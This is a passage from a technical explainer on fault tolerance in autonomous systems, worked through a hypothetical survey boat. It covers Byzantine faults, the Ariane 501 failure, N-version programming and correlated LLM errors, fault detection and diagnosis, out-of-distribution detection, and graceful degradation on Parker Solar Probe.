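| Hot standby pair, changeover works 95% of the time | 0.0014 | 0.0023 |
| Two-out-of-three vote | 0.0012 | 0.0020 |

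The perfect pair beats the triplet because it needs only one working computer. The triplet does slightly better than the more realistic pair because voting masks a wrong answer without having to identify the faulty computer. But the voter is a single point of failure, and if it failed on more than about 1.9% of voyages, the triplet would be no better than one computer.

### When a unit gives conflicting data

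Voting also requires the working computers to start from the same data. A faulty part can give them different data. For example, a weak signal on a shared wire may register as a 1 at one computer and a 0 at another. Engineers now call this kind of fault a Byzantine fault. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) analysed such faults by imagining generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors.

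Suppose a position receiver on the survey boat tells computers A and B whether the boat is inside the shipping lane, and the computers then compare what they received. A received "inside", but B reports "outside". B may be faulty, or the receiver may have sent the two computers different answers and B is correctly reporting its own. A can't tell these cases apart. It must act on "inside" if the receiver is sound, so it must also do so if the receiver is faulty. By the same reasoning, B must act on the "outside" it received. A faulty receiver can therefore make two sound computers disagree about whether the boat may stop.

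Three participants can't tolerate even one such fault, and Lamport and colleagues extend the result to larger groups. If some method let 3*f* units tolerate *f* faults, each of three units could simulate *f* of them, and three units would then tolerate one fault, which is impossible. So tolerating *f* faults takes at least 3*f* + 1 participants. (They warn readers to distrust informal arguments like the one about A and B, which have "proved" false results too, and refer to a rigorous proof.)

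With a third computer, C, the boat has four participants, counting the receiver. Each computer sends the value it received to the other two, then takes the majority of its three values. If C is faulty, it can corrupt only one of the three values that A and B each hold. If the receiver is faulty instead, the computers are all sound, so they hold the same three values and reach the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, so the boat also needs a second source of position.

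Tolerating one fault takes four participants and nine messages for each value. Tolerating two takes seven participants and up to 156 messages. Designers can avoid needing 3*f* + 1 participants to tolerate *f* faults if units use signatures that no faulty unit can forge, because a unit can then prove what another unit sent it. They can also avoid it by assuming that a broken unit goes silent and never sends anything false. Lamport and colleagues accept that engineers often make this assumption, but reject it for systems that need extremely high reliability.

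### Ariane 501

This arithmetic doesn't help when every unit contains the same design error. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996, after both units that measured its attitude and motion shut down. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) describes them as a hot standby pair with identical hardware and software.

The error was in a function that aligned the units before launch. It did nothing useful after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of a requirement left over from Ariane 4. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, and a value that depended on this speed became too large for a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The code did not protect the conversion to that format, so it raised an exception, and the specification required the processor to shut down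 after any exception of this kind.

The standby unit stopped first, and the active unit stopped in the next 72-millisecond data cycle, leaving the main computer with no working unit to switch to. The computer then treated the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

The board blamed the Ariane programme's culture of planning only for random hardware failures. Shutting down a unit with a random fault is sensible because its partner is probably fine. Here, the practice of shutting down faulty units switched off two whose hardware was healthy. The board suggested that the units could have kept supplying their best estimates of attitude, and ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* includes a rule that no sensor may stop sending best-effort data.

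Two different programs might have saved the rocket, since a second team could have protected the conversion, as the existing code did for four of the seven variables at risk. But the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the units' specification. Any team working from that document would have lacked the same information and had the same instruction to shut down.

### Different programs, similar mistakes

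In N-version programming, separate teams write several programs from one specification, and a voter compares their outputs. Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately, and each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared its outputs with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust.

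Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, there would have been only about 127 joint failures. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% level, with a test statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33.

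The shared faults were mostly subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. The joint failures included versions from both universities, so a shared classroom doesn't explain them.

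The result started a long dispute with Algirdas Avižienis, who had helped to propose the technique, and several of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote these critics at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics argued that the experiment's student programmers had followed a casual process with too little testing, on a problem too small to allow much diversity. They pointed to their own experiment with six programs in six languages, where only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

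Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults is the wrong test, since different faults had made their programs fail on the same input. They added that the critics' 64-page specification had dictated many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. Their account is partisan, but a NASA-led group that included one of the critics supported their main point. The group tested 20 programs for *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* and also found that failures were not independent.

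N-version programming can still help when failures are correlated. In the 1986 experiment, single versions failed on an average of 0.0007 of inputs, and groups of three with a majority vote failed on 0.00004. Voting reduced failures by a factor of about 17, but the rate would have been about 0.000001 if the versions had failed independently. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Hatton later showed that correlated versions can still give worthwhile gains. It is dangerous, though, to claim the failure rate that independence would give. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

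### Learned components

Cost used to limit N-version programming, because *N* versions cost roughly *N* times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have revived interest in it by making programs cheap to produce. Designers can also run several models side by side and combine their outputs by voting. Either way, the benefit depends on whether the models make different mistakes.

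In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often more than 350 models made the same mistakes. On one set of four-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. Shared errors undermine voting because two models that agree on a wrong answer outvote a third that is right. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and used different architectures. A designer who picks the three most accurate models may therefore get models that are especially likely to make the same mistakes.

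*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that errors by three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If the errors are equally large, averaging three forecasts with that correlation reduces the variance of the error by only 15%, rather than the 67% expected from three independent forecasts.

Choosing dissimilar models helps somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how alike 38 models were from how well their answers to open-ended prompts compressed together. They then measured shared wrong answers on ten other benchmarks, using a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance. The most similar pairs averaged 0.167, and the least similar averaged 0.086, which is about half as high but still above chance.

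These tests used language models, so the numbers don't apply to the classifier that recognises ships in the survey boat's camera images. The mechanism could easily be the same, though. Two classifiers trained on photographs with no unlit wooden boats may both miss one, even if different teams built them.

Sensors of different types protect better than identical ones because their physical weaknesses differ. Low sun can blind a camera while a radar keeps measuring range. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) identifies faults that this diversity doesn't cover. A calibration error shifts one sensor's picture relative to another's while both appear to be working normally, and a software delay can corrupt the data before the system combines it.

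Designers can measure how often sensors fail together. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) sorts each object in labelled road scenes by whether the camera detector, the laser-ranging (lidar) detector, both or neither found it. The survey boat's designers could do the same in a trial with 1,000 small craft at known positions. Suppose the camera misses 50 craft and the radar misses 40. If the misses were independent, about 2 craft would escape both sensors. If 15 do, the radar is still worth having, but a safety calculation that multiplied the two miss rates would underestimate the joint misses by a factor of more than seven.

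*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) distinguishes how much LLM-written versions of a program differ in their code from whether they fail on the same inputs. This distinction is useful because two programs can have very different code and still be based on the same misunderstanding.

### What another unit costs

Each added unit takes up weight, power and testing time. It also adds components that can fail, and Knight and Leveson note that this can even make the whole system less reliable. Bychkov (2026), in *Formalization and quantitative metrics for functional stability of edge computing systems*, writes that small computers in the field rarely have enough power and processing capacity to run full duplicates. Larger projects limit redundancy too. Jones and colleagues explain that NASA missions in Parker Solar Probe's risk class typically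 duplicate all their essential functions, but fault management has to balance the project's risk against the cost of developing, testing and operating it.

For the survey boat, a third computer that draws 20 watts would use 4 kilowatt-hours over the voyage. If changeover always worked, it would lower the chance of losing all the computers from 0.135% to 0.101%. But if the boat's only engine fails permanently on one voyage in 200, the third computer makes little difference overall, because the chance of losing either the engine or all the computers falls only from 0.63% to 0.60%.

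An anchor that held the boat after four out of five engine failures would reduce the risk much more. With two computers on board, the chance that the boat ends up adrift or without a working computer would fall to about 0.23%. An anchor needs no software, and one that drops under its own weight needs no power. A storm could swamp the engine and drag the anchor at the same time, so the designers would have to check the four-in-five figure in rough water before relying on it.

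## Detecting and diagnosing faults on board

An anchor or a spare compass helps only after the boat detects a fault. Fault management has four steps. Detection establishes that there is a fault, isolation finds the part responsible, containment stops its error from spreading, and recovery restores service.

Suppose the corroded connector makes the survey boat's compass read 20 degrees too high. The autopilot steers by the compass, so it turns the boat 20 degrees to the left to bring the reading back on target. At 4 m/s, the boat moves away from its survey line at about 1.4 m/s. Monitoring software detects the growing gap between the satellite positions and the expected track, and a diagnosis program traces it to the compass. To contain the error, the boat stops using the compass and marks the depth readings since the fault as doubtful. It recovers by steering from successive satellite positions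 and going back over the stretch it missed.

A system sometimes has to contain a fault before it can isolate the cause. Collision avoidance also depends on the heading, so it should stop relying on the compass as soon as the instruments disagree, even if the boat hasn't yet identified the faulty one. Designers need to plan the response to a fault as carefully as its detection. On Ariane 501, detection worked, but the prescribed shutdown led to the loss of the rocket.

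### Limits, timers and predictions

A limit check compares a reading with fixed bounds. It needs no other information, but it misses any wrong value within those bounds. A compass can correctly read anything from 0 to 360 degrees, so a limit on the heading would not catch a wrong reading in that range. A limit on how fast the heading changes would catch a sudden jump of 20 degrees, but not a faulty connector that adds one degree of error a minute.

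A watchdog timer restarts a computer if the software fails to reset the timer at regular intervals. The timer must run on hardware that keeps working when the software hangs. It detects crashes and endless loops, but not a program that resets the timer on schedule while steering by a false heading.

A more capable check predicts what a sensor should read and compares the prediction with the measurement. Engineers call the difference a residual. The survey boat's software could predict the boat's position 20 seconds ahead from its compass heading and speed. A 20-degree compass error would put the boat 27 metres to one side of the predicted position. But a current of 0.5 m/s would move it 10 metres, and the satellite position might be wrong by 5 metres, so the designers might set the alarm threshold at 15 metres. In still water, a compass error of less than about 11 degrees would then go undetected.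 The method needs an accurate model, and it misses faults whose effects are smaller than the model's errors.

The threshold can change with the situation. *Global Task-aware Fault Detection, Identification For On-Orbit Multi-Spacecraft Collaborative Inspection* (2025) recalculates it for each spacecraft in a group according to what that spacecraft should be able to see. In one simulation, this method detected an actuator fault even though the fault happened to improve the group's overall performance. A check for poor performance alone would have missed it.

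### When most alarms are false

Suppose a fault occurs 0.0001 times an hour, the rate assumed earlier for each of the boat's computers, and a monitor detects 99% of these faults. The monitor also raises 0.001 false alarms an hour, or one every 1,000 hours, which sounds very good. Real alarms arrive at a rate of 0.000099 an hour, so the share of alarms that are real is:

0.000099 / (0.000099 + 0.001) = 0.09

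Only about 9% of the alarms are real. Catching every fault would barely change this, because the false alarms come from the many hours when nothing is wrong. A boat with 100 such monitors would average 20 false alarms and two real ones on a 200-hour voyage.

A common remedy for false alarms is to raise the alarm only after three bad readings in a row. If the boat takes one reading a second, 0.001 false alarms an hour means one false reading in 3.6 million. If false readings were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 1.5 trillion years, which is a good reason to doubt that they are independent. False readings usually have a cause that lasts, such as spray on a sensor, so after one false reading another is more likely.

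The table shows how much this matters. It assumes that a real fault persists, so the monitor still detects 99% of them.

| Alarm rule | Chance that a false reading persists for another second | False alarms an hour | Share of alarms that are real | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bad reading | Any | 0.001 | 9% | None |
| Three in a row, one second apart | Independent readings | Almost none | Almost 100% | 2 seconds |
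| Three in a row, one second apart | 50% | 0.00025 | 28% | 2 seconds |
| Three in a row, one second apart | 90% | 0.00081 | 11% | 2 seconds |
| One bad reading, confirmed 10 and 20 seconds later | 90% | 0.00012 | 45% | 20 seconds |

Spacing the readings out gives the disturbance time to pass, but 20 seconds is more than half the 35-second margin that the boat's collision-avoidance requirement leaves in a storm. Intermittent faults are also a problem, because a connector that loses contact for one second at a time would never produce three bad readings in a row.

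Adding detectors can make false alarms more frequent. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor that pairs a detector for erratic robot movements with another for lack of progress on the task. Raising an alarm whenever either detector fires covers more kinds of failure but can, in the worst case, increase the risk of false alarms. If the survey boat had two detectors that each raised 0.001 false alarms an hour, never at the same time, less than 5% of alarms would be real, even if together the detectors caught every fault.

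Whether 9% is acceptable depends on what the alarm sets off. If it only triggers a second check, ten false alarms for each real one do little harm, but abandoning the survey each time would not be worthwhile. *RESCUE* (2026) measured this trade-off for robots whose learned controllers turn images and instructions into movements. It compared 128,340 alternative continuations of 1,562 runs to find out what intervening after an alarm would have changed. It found that some monitors that did well on the usual measures of detection and timing did net harm after accounting for false alarms, the frequency of failures and the downsides of intervening.

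### Finding the faulty part

Consistency-based diagnosis starts from rules that describe how each part behaves when it works. If the readings contradict the rules, the program drops the rule for one part at a time and checks whether the contradiction disappears.

Suppose the survey boat was heading 90 degrees before its compass fault. Its gyroscope has since recorded a 20-degree turn to the left, which makes the heading 70 degrees. The satellite positions also show a course of 70 degrees, but the compass still reads 90. Ignoring the compass leaves two instruments that agree, while ignoring either of the others leaves a conflict, so a compass fault is the only single fault that explains the readings. Without the gyroscope, the boat could detect that the compass and satellite positions disagreed but couldn't tell which was wrong.

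So the method needs overlapping measurements. It can also give the wrong diagnosis if two instruments are wrong in the same way, because the program normally chooses the explanation with fewer faults. In principle the rules need to describe only normal behaviour, but Ragan (2025), in *Planning for an Uncertain Future*, notes that engineers often have to tailor them to each failure. Ragan describes these methods as simple, robust and easy to understand, but poor at handling noise and uncertainty.

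NASA tried this kind of diagnosis in space in May 1999, when software called Remote Agent controlled the Deep Space 1 probe during a short experiment. Its diagnosis program, Livingstone, identified simulated faults, including a stuck thruster valve. A real fault interrupted the experiment when two of Remote Agent's own tasks each waited for the other. Livingstone could not have diagnosed this fault because it modeled the spacecraft's hardware, not Remote Agent's software.

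Spacecraft with a fault have usually entered safe mode, a protective state with reduced functions, and waited for engineers on the ground to diagnose the problem. In *Simulating Fault Protection and GNC Interactions for System-Level Behavior Assessments*, Fesq, Sternberg and colleagues (2025) describe a project at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that aims to avoid entering safe mode and waiting when it isn't necessary. They point out that current fault protection typically tolerates only one fault, although redundant parts would often allow a spacecraft to survive several.

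The JPL project connects a diagnosis program called MONSID to a simulated attitude control system with redundant sensors and actuators. MONSID finds the faulty components by dropping rules, as in the compass example. Another program then checks whether enough working components remain to keep control, and selects a mode that uses them. A spacecraft with four reaction wheels, which turn it by changing speed, can usually manage with three. If it lost one wheel and one of two sun sensors, it could still point where it needed to.

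In simulation, Fesq and colleagues demonstrated this response to several simultaneous faults. They expect on-board diagnosis to reduce testing time and the time a spacecraft spends out of service, but give no figures for these reductions or for wrong diagnoses. A wrong diagnosis could be harmful here because the spacecraft would keep using the faulty part.

### Choosing actions that reveal the fault

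Probabilistic diagnosis estimates how likely each remaining explanation is. Suppose the survey boat has no gyroscope, and its compass fails three times as often as its satellite receiver. When the two disagree, the odds are 3 to 1 that the compass is at fault. Now suppose the receiver reports strong signals from nine satellites, which a working receiver does 95% of the time and a faulty one 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the odds become 3 × 0.95 / 0.20, or about 14 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. The calculation requires failure rates and the chance of each reading under each fault, and designers often have to guess both. It also divides all the probability among the listed faults, so it can assign a high probability to the wrong fault when the real fault isn't listed.

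Sometimes waiting for more readings doesn't help. A 7-degree compass error makes the boat drift sideways at about 0.5 m/s, just as a current might. If the boat turns round, a current keeps pushing it in the same direction over the ground, while a constant compass error makes it drift the opposite way. Turning round would therefore distinguish the two causes, provided the boat had room.

*Online tree-based planning for active spacecraft fault estimation and collision avoidance* (Ragan, Rivière and colleagues, 2024) presents a planner called s-FEAST that automates this kind of test. The planner keeps a probability for each possible fault, with a separate estimate of the vehicle's position and motion under each one. It then simulates sequences of actions and the observations that might follow, concentrating on the branches that have scored well.

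The planner scores each plan by how little doubt it would leave about the fault, measured as the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible faults. This sum is 0.025 when 40 faults are equally likely and 1 when one fault is certain. The planner must also keep the probability of being in a safe position at 90% or more at every step. It samples possible positions, calculates the safety margin for each, and applies Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for a distribution of any shape. With many samples, the average margin must be at least 3.2 standard deviations. A normal distribution would need only about 1.3, so the planner rejects some actions that are safe enough.

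The scoring ranks safety above information. In a plan of *K* steps, each safe step scores at least *K*/(*K* + 1) and an unsafe step scores zero. With four steps, a plan with only safe steps scores at least 3.2, and a plan with one unsafe step scores at most 3, however much information it would provide.

Ragan and colleagues tested s-FEAST on a robot that floats across a flat floor on air bearings, much as a spacecraft coasts. The robot started on a collision course with a model comet, and both of the thrusters it would normally use to brake had failed. Passive monitoring would probably not have detected this until the robot tried to slow down. With s-FEAST, the robot turned, identified the failure and avoided the comet. It hit the comet when it used a planner designed to gain information without considering safety.

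Ragan compared s-FEAST with other planners in 1,000 simulated trials of each of two scenarios. In one, the braking thrusters had failed completely. In the other, they had lost 80% of their thrust, and the forward thrusters were stuck on at 10%. The table gives the percentage of collision-course trials that stayed safe throughout.

| Planner | Braking thrusters dead | Braking thrusters weak, forward thrusters stuck on |
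|---|---|---|
| s-FEAST, 200 simulated futures per step | 77.8% | 84.9% |
| s-FEAST, 80 simulated futures per step | 62.4% | 69.9% |
| Safety of the next step only, assuming the likeliest fault | 39.7% | 3.6% |
| Safe route over several steps, assuming the likeliest fault | 35.4% | 0.1% |
| Most informative next step that looks safe | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Random actions | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Although s-FEAST did much better than the other planners, it still failed in many trials. The robot's processor simulated about 85 futures in the 0.78 seconds available per step, close to the setting at which 30% to 38% of simulated runs became unsafe. More computing power should help, since safety improved with more simulation.

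The planner also needs an accurate model and a list of possible faults. Ragan had to calibrate the robot's model for the remaining friction before it performed reliably. Ragan recommends s-FEAST for faults that a vehicle must diagnose within minutes; if it has only seconds, switching to a complete backup may be better. Caltech's *new approach to autonomous vehicle safety* describes s-FEAST as an emergency response that takes over the computer when something seems wrong and then hands back control. A vehicle could also run it before a risky manoeuvre. The team has also adapted it to a tracked ground vehicle and reports a successful test.

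### Failures with no broken part

The faults described so far all involve a part or program that stopped working properly. But a learned perception system, such as the classifier that recognises ships in the boat's camera images, can fail even when the camera and computer work perfectly.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a system that recognises traffic signs. A car developed for Europe might encounter a Chinese sign, which is outside its operating domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training data may contain too few pictures of it. Even with enough pictures, training may produce a model that doesn't recognise the sign.

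Familiar objects can also look different. A classifier trained on daytime images of ships may fail to recognize them at night. The distribution of inputs, *p*(*x*), has changed, but the correct label for a given input, *p*(*y*|*x*), has not. Hodge and colleagues list ordinary faults among the causes of such changes, such as a worn camera mount that vibrates.

Limit checks and watchdog timers miss these failures because the image is valid and the program runs on time. Designers therefore add out-of-distribution detectors, which flag unfamiliar inputs. Many use the classifier itself, and treat an image as unfamiliar if the classifier's confidence in its label is low or if the features it computes for the image are far from those of the training images.

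*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither signal measures unfamiliarity. A classifier trained to separate cars from trucks may confidently label a dog as a truck if the dog shares the features that distinguish trucks from cars. A familiar image can also be ambiguous, for example because it shows two objects. When Li, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, a feature-based detector scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

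They also tested 14 larger image classifiers with detectors based on uncertainty. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detectors also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. Larger models did better, but on a hard test, any detector using even the largest model's features would have an error rate above 5%. Training a classifier with an extra "anything else" category worked only when the new objects resembled the examples in that category. Including pictures of floating containers might help the survey boat flag containers but not help it much with a capsized hull.

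Reported error rates are much lower on road scenes, but they aren't comparable with the 60% above, which is for unfamiliar images that a detector misses. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes the usual road-scene benchmarks, which contain animals, unusual vehicles, boxes and debris. Error on these benchmarks is the share of ordinary pixels that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. On one of them, *OoDDINO* (2025) reports an error of 0.06% for its own method and 10.36% for a simple detector based on the classifier's confidence. In an image of two million pixels, 0.06% is about 1,200 wrongly flagged pixels in every frame.

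Even a correct alarm may not identify the problem. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that several detectors separated familiar from unfamiliar images well, but gave similar scores to very different kinds of unfamiliar image. The survey boat might therefore be unable to tell whether to clean its lens or keep clear of an unknown object. A radar echo would help, because the boat can avoid the source of the echo without recognising it.

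Another approach is to monitor a learned controller for signs of failure, whether or not the input is unfamiliar. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) tested a monitor that reads a robot controller's internal signals. In 77 failed and 88 successful runs, it caught 99% of the failures and raised false alarms in 3% of the successes, so about 97% of its alarms were real. If the robot failed only once in 100 runs, only 25% of the alarms would be real at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

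There is less evidence from physical robots. That monitor had at most 14 real failures of any one task to learn from. In 40 trials of a packing task, *RoboMonitor* (2026) detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13. It triggered no false recoveries, but 40 trials are too few to rule out a false-trigger rate of up to about 7%. A survey boat's designers would also have few failures to learn from, because a classifier good enough to use at sea would rarely fail during testing.

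## Reducing functions in a planned order

After the survey boat detects a fault, it may no longer be able to run all its functions at once. Graceful degradation means giving up the less important functions in a planned order so that the essential ones continue. Designers have to set that order before the boat departs.

### From a ranking to a table of modes

Designers first rank the system's functions by importance. On the survey boat, avoiding ships comes first, followed by knowing its own position, reporting to shore and mapping the seabed. Designers then list what each function needs. Avoiding ships takes a radar or camera, a heading, a computer and the engine. Mapping takes the sonar, a computer, an accurate position and the engine. This list shows what the boat would gain by giving something up. If the engine is overheating, for example, slowing down helps, but switching off the sonar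 only saves battery power.

The designers then group the functions into a few modes and set limits for each. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act physically, argues that a degraded mode needs its own explicit limits and isn't just normal operation with worse performance.

Suppose the overheating engine limits the boat to 2 m/s. It now needs 110 seconds to turn and move 200 metres aside, up from 60. If it can detect ships no farther than 1.5 km away, the edge of its operating domain, a ship approaching head-on reaches it after 150 seconds. That leaves 40 seconds to spare instead of 65. To restore the 65 seconds, the boat must detect ships at 1.75 km. It would also need 25 minutes to travel from the middle of the shipping lane to a point 2 km outside it, but the requirement is 14 minutes or less. So in the slower mode, the boat needs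 a longer detection range than in full survey and must stay out of the lane.

A set of modes for the boat might look like this, with illustrative limits.

| Mode | What the boat does | Limits | Enters when | Leaves when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full survey | Maps at 4 m/s | Waves up to 2.5 m, ships detectable at 1.5 km | The survey starts | Another mode's entry condition applies |
| Reduced speed | Maps at 2 m/s | Waves up to 2.5 m, ships detectable at 1.75 km, no entry to the lane | The engine passes 95°C | The engine stays below 80°C for 30 minutes |
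| Holding position | Stops mapping and uses the engine to stay in place | At least 2 km from the lane, with enough fuel left to return | The sonar fails, or conditions break a mapping mode's limits | The sonar passes a test and conditions stay within limits for an hour |
| Controlled return | Sails to sheltered water without mapping | Enough fuel for the trip | Fuel falls to the return reserve, or a fault lasts 12 hours | An operator approves |
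| Anchored | Keeps its light, position receiver and radio running | Water shallow enough for the chain | The engine won't restart | The engine runs again, and then only to return |

The designers must also show that the boat can always reach an acceptable mode. For each mode, each fault they claim to tolerate and each stretch of the route, they check that the boat has enough working parts, energy and time left to do so.

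On the survey boat, this check fails if the engine dies in deep water, because every mode except anchoring needs the engine. If water shallow enough to anchor in begins 2 km downwind, the boat drifts there in 67 minutes and is still 4 km from the lane. If the whole 6 km to the lane is too deep, the designers have to move the survey line, fit a second engine, or add this case to the list of failures the boat will not survive. Even in shallow water, safety depends on the anchor holding, and the earlier estimate was that it would hold after only four out of five engine failures.

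### A stable state has to last

If a vehicle can't finish its task, the planned sequence should end in a minimal risk condition, the safest stable state the vehicle can still reach. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, the right state depends on the task and on the machine's body. A robot arm fixed to the floor can usually just stop. A balancing robot may fall if it stops, and a robot holding something hot may have to put it down first. Location also matters, since anchoring suits the survey boat in a quiet bay but would leave it immobile among ships in the lane.

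The equivalent for spacecraft is safe mode. ESA's *Solar Orbiter prepared for worst case scenario* describes a version in which the software restarts with only the most basic functions. The spacecraft must then survive until engineers on Earth work out what to do.

The survey boat has the same problem at anchor. Suppose its battery holds 2.4 kilowatt-hours and its electronics draw 100 watts, so it lasts 24 hours, but a recovery vessel takes 48 hours to arrive. Switching off the radar and the survey computer cuts the load to 40 watts and extends the battery life to 60 hours. The boat needs radar under way to avoid ships, but it can't steer clear of them with a dead engine, so the ranking of functions has to change with the mode.

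Holding position uses fuel. If the boat has 60 litres left, needs 48 to get home and burns one litre an hour to stay in place, it must leave within 12 hours, whether or not anyone has answered. The designers therefore have to budget energy for a safe recovery as well as for the survey.

### Parker Solar Probe

A spacecraft close to the Sun would not survive if it shut down most of its functions and waited. NASA's Parker Solar Probe, launched in August 2018, must stay in the shadow of its heat shield. *Fault Management Peer Review Day 1* (Kubota, 2013), a design review, gave a pointing margin of about 2 degrees at closest approach, where sunlight would be 475 times as strong as at Earth. The solar panels have to reach far enough out of the shadow to generate power, and pumps circulate water through them to carry away the heat. An error of 0.1 degrees in the angle of one panel wing would add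 131.5 watts of heat, about 2% of what the cooling system could remove.

Some faults needed a response within seconds, and the longest expected gap in communication was 34 days, so nobody on Earth could step in quickly enough. Global Science's *La sonda Parker Solar entra di nuovo nella corona solare* reports that the probe spent several days of its 28th close pass out of contact, partly because keeping the shield towards the Sun took priority over pointing an antenna at Earth.

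Jones and colleagues explain that the spacecraft must keep continuous control of its attitude, its wing angle and its cooling. They divide faults into local and critical. The spacecraft can trace a local fault to a particular subsystem, and handles it while remaining in its operational mode. That mode has three levels, which depend on factors such as battery charge and how much control the spacecraft has over its attitude. A critical fault immediately threatens the mission, and its cause may be unknown. Each of the nine critical fault conditions leads to one of three safe modes. The table combines these triggers with the actions and exits planned in Kubota's *Fault Management Peer Review Day 2* (2013).

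| Safe mode | Trigger | Main actions | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar array | Any of seven power or temperature conditions, such as a low battery or sunlight passing the edge of the shadow | Switch processors, shed electrical load, move the wings to a safe angle | Automatic, based on time and temperature |
| Standby | Too many switches between processors | Stop most further switching, shed load | Command from Earth |
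| Earth acquisition | No sign of contact from Earth for too long | Restart the radios, try different antennas, rotate about the line to the Sun | Command from Earth |

The planned response to stray sunlight had two stages. Sensors near the edge of the shadow would detect the light before it reached anything else. The spacecraft would first try to correct its pointing with its normal control software still running, without entering safe mode. If it tilted further, it would enter safe mode and move the wings, gaining some thermal margin while it continued to correct its pointing. The design needed about 5.4 of the 10 seconds allowed to detect the problem and command the wings to move.

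Safe mode also had to be sustainable. Engineers planned to set the low-battery alarm early enough that the charge would never fall below 140 watt-hours, enough to run the maximum load of 440 watts for 19 minutes. If a burst of solar particles blinded the star trackers, the cameras that measure attitude from the stars, the spacecraft would rely on its gyroscopes, whose errors grow with time. Kubota required the gyroscopes to keep the spacecraft in the shadow for 24 hours and estimated the chance of a longer burst at under 2%. These figures come from the preliminary design, so the values in flight may differ.

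### How failure analysis shaped Parker's responses

The Parker team built these responses from a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). An FMEA usually asks what could fail and how badly. The team also asked whether each failure could let direct sunlight reach unprotected parts. They recorded how the spacecraft or the ground would detect the failure, how long detection would take, what would respond and how long the fix would take. If those times add up to more than the spacecraft can survive, the designers have to change something. NASA's *Solar Probe Plus (SPP) Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2013), which uses the probe's earlier name, documents the analysis in 317 pages.

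The severity scale ran from loss of the spacecraft, through loss of three or more mission objectives and loss to any objective, to little or no loss. Failures in the systems that watch for hazards had their own label. The separate label is useful because a broken monitor does no harm until the spacecraft needs it, so an analyst could easily rate the failure as minor.

The team then re-sorted the analysis by effect. Overheated solar panels, for example, could result from a fault in the wing control, the attitude control or the cooling system, but moving the wings to a safe angle helps in each case. The spacecraft can therefore act before it finds the cause. Jones and colleagues say this also protects against "unknown unknowns", which seems right as long as the unknown fault produces an effect that the sensors measure.

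The spacecraft made its closest approach yet on 24 December 2024. Eight days later, it sent confirmation that its systems and instruments were working normally (Buckley, 2025, *Parker Solar Probe reports healthy status after solar encounter*). A successful pass is good evidence for the shield and the pointing, but weaker evidence for the safe modes, because only a critical fault would activate them.

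### Measuring how much of the job survives

Engineers can measure resilience as the performance a system delivers over a period, divided by the performance they planned for that period:

resilience = ∫ delivered(*t*) d*t* / ∫ planned(*t*) d*t*

If the survey boat works at half speed for 20 of its 200 hours and at full speed for the rest, it delivers (180 + 10)/200, or 95%, of its full-speed output. If it aborts halfway, it delivers 50%. Bychkov uses a similar ratio but caps performance at the normal level at every moment, so a fast stretch can't make up for an outage.

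A survey that runs for half its planned hours doesn't necessarily deliver half its value. If the boat surveys every second line first and fills in the gaps later, an abort at the halfway point leaves a coarse map of the whole area, whereas working from one side to the other leaves a detailed map of only half. Murray and colleagues argue that measures of resilience should relate to the quality of the science as well as to risk and cost, but a ratio of hours is the same for both maps.

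The average can also hide danger. Another boat that mapped at full speed for 190 hours and drifted in the shipping lane for the other 10 would also score 95%. A minute without collision avoidance is less than 0.01% of the voyage. Safety functions therefore need a separate limit that good performance elsewhere can't offset.

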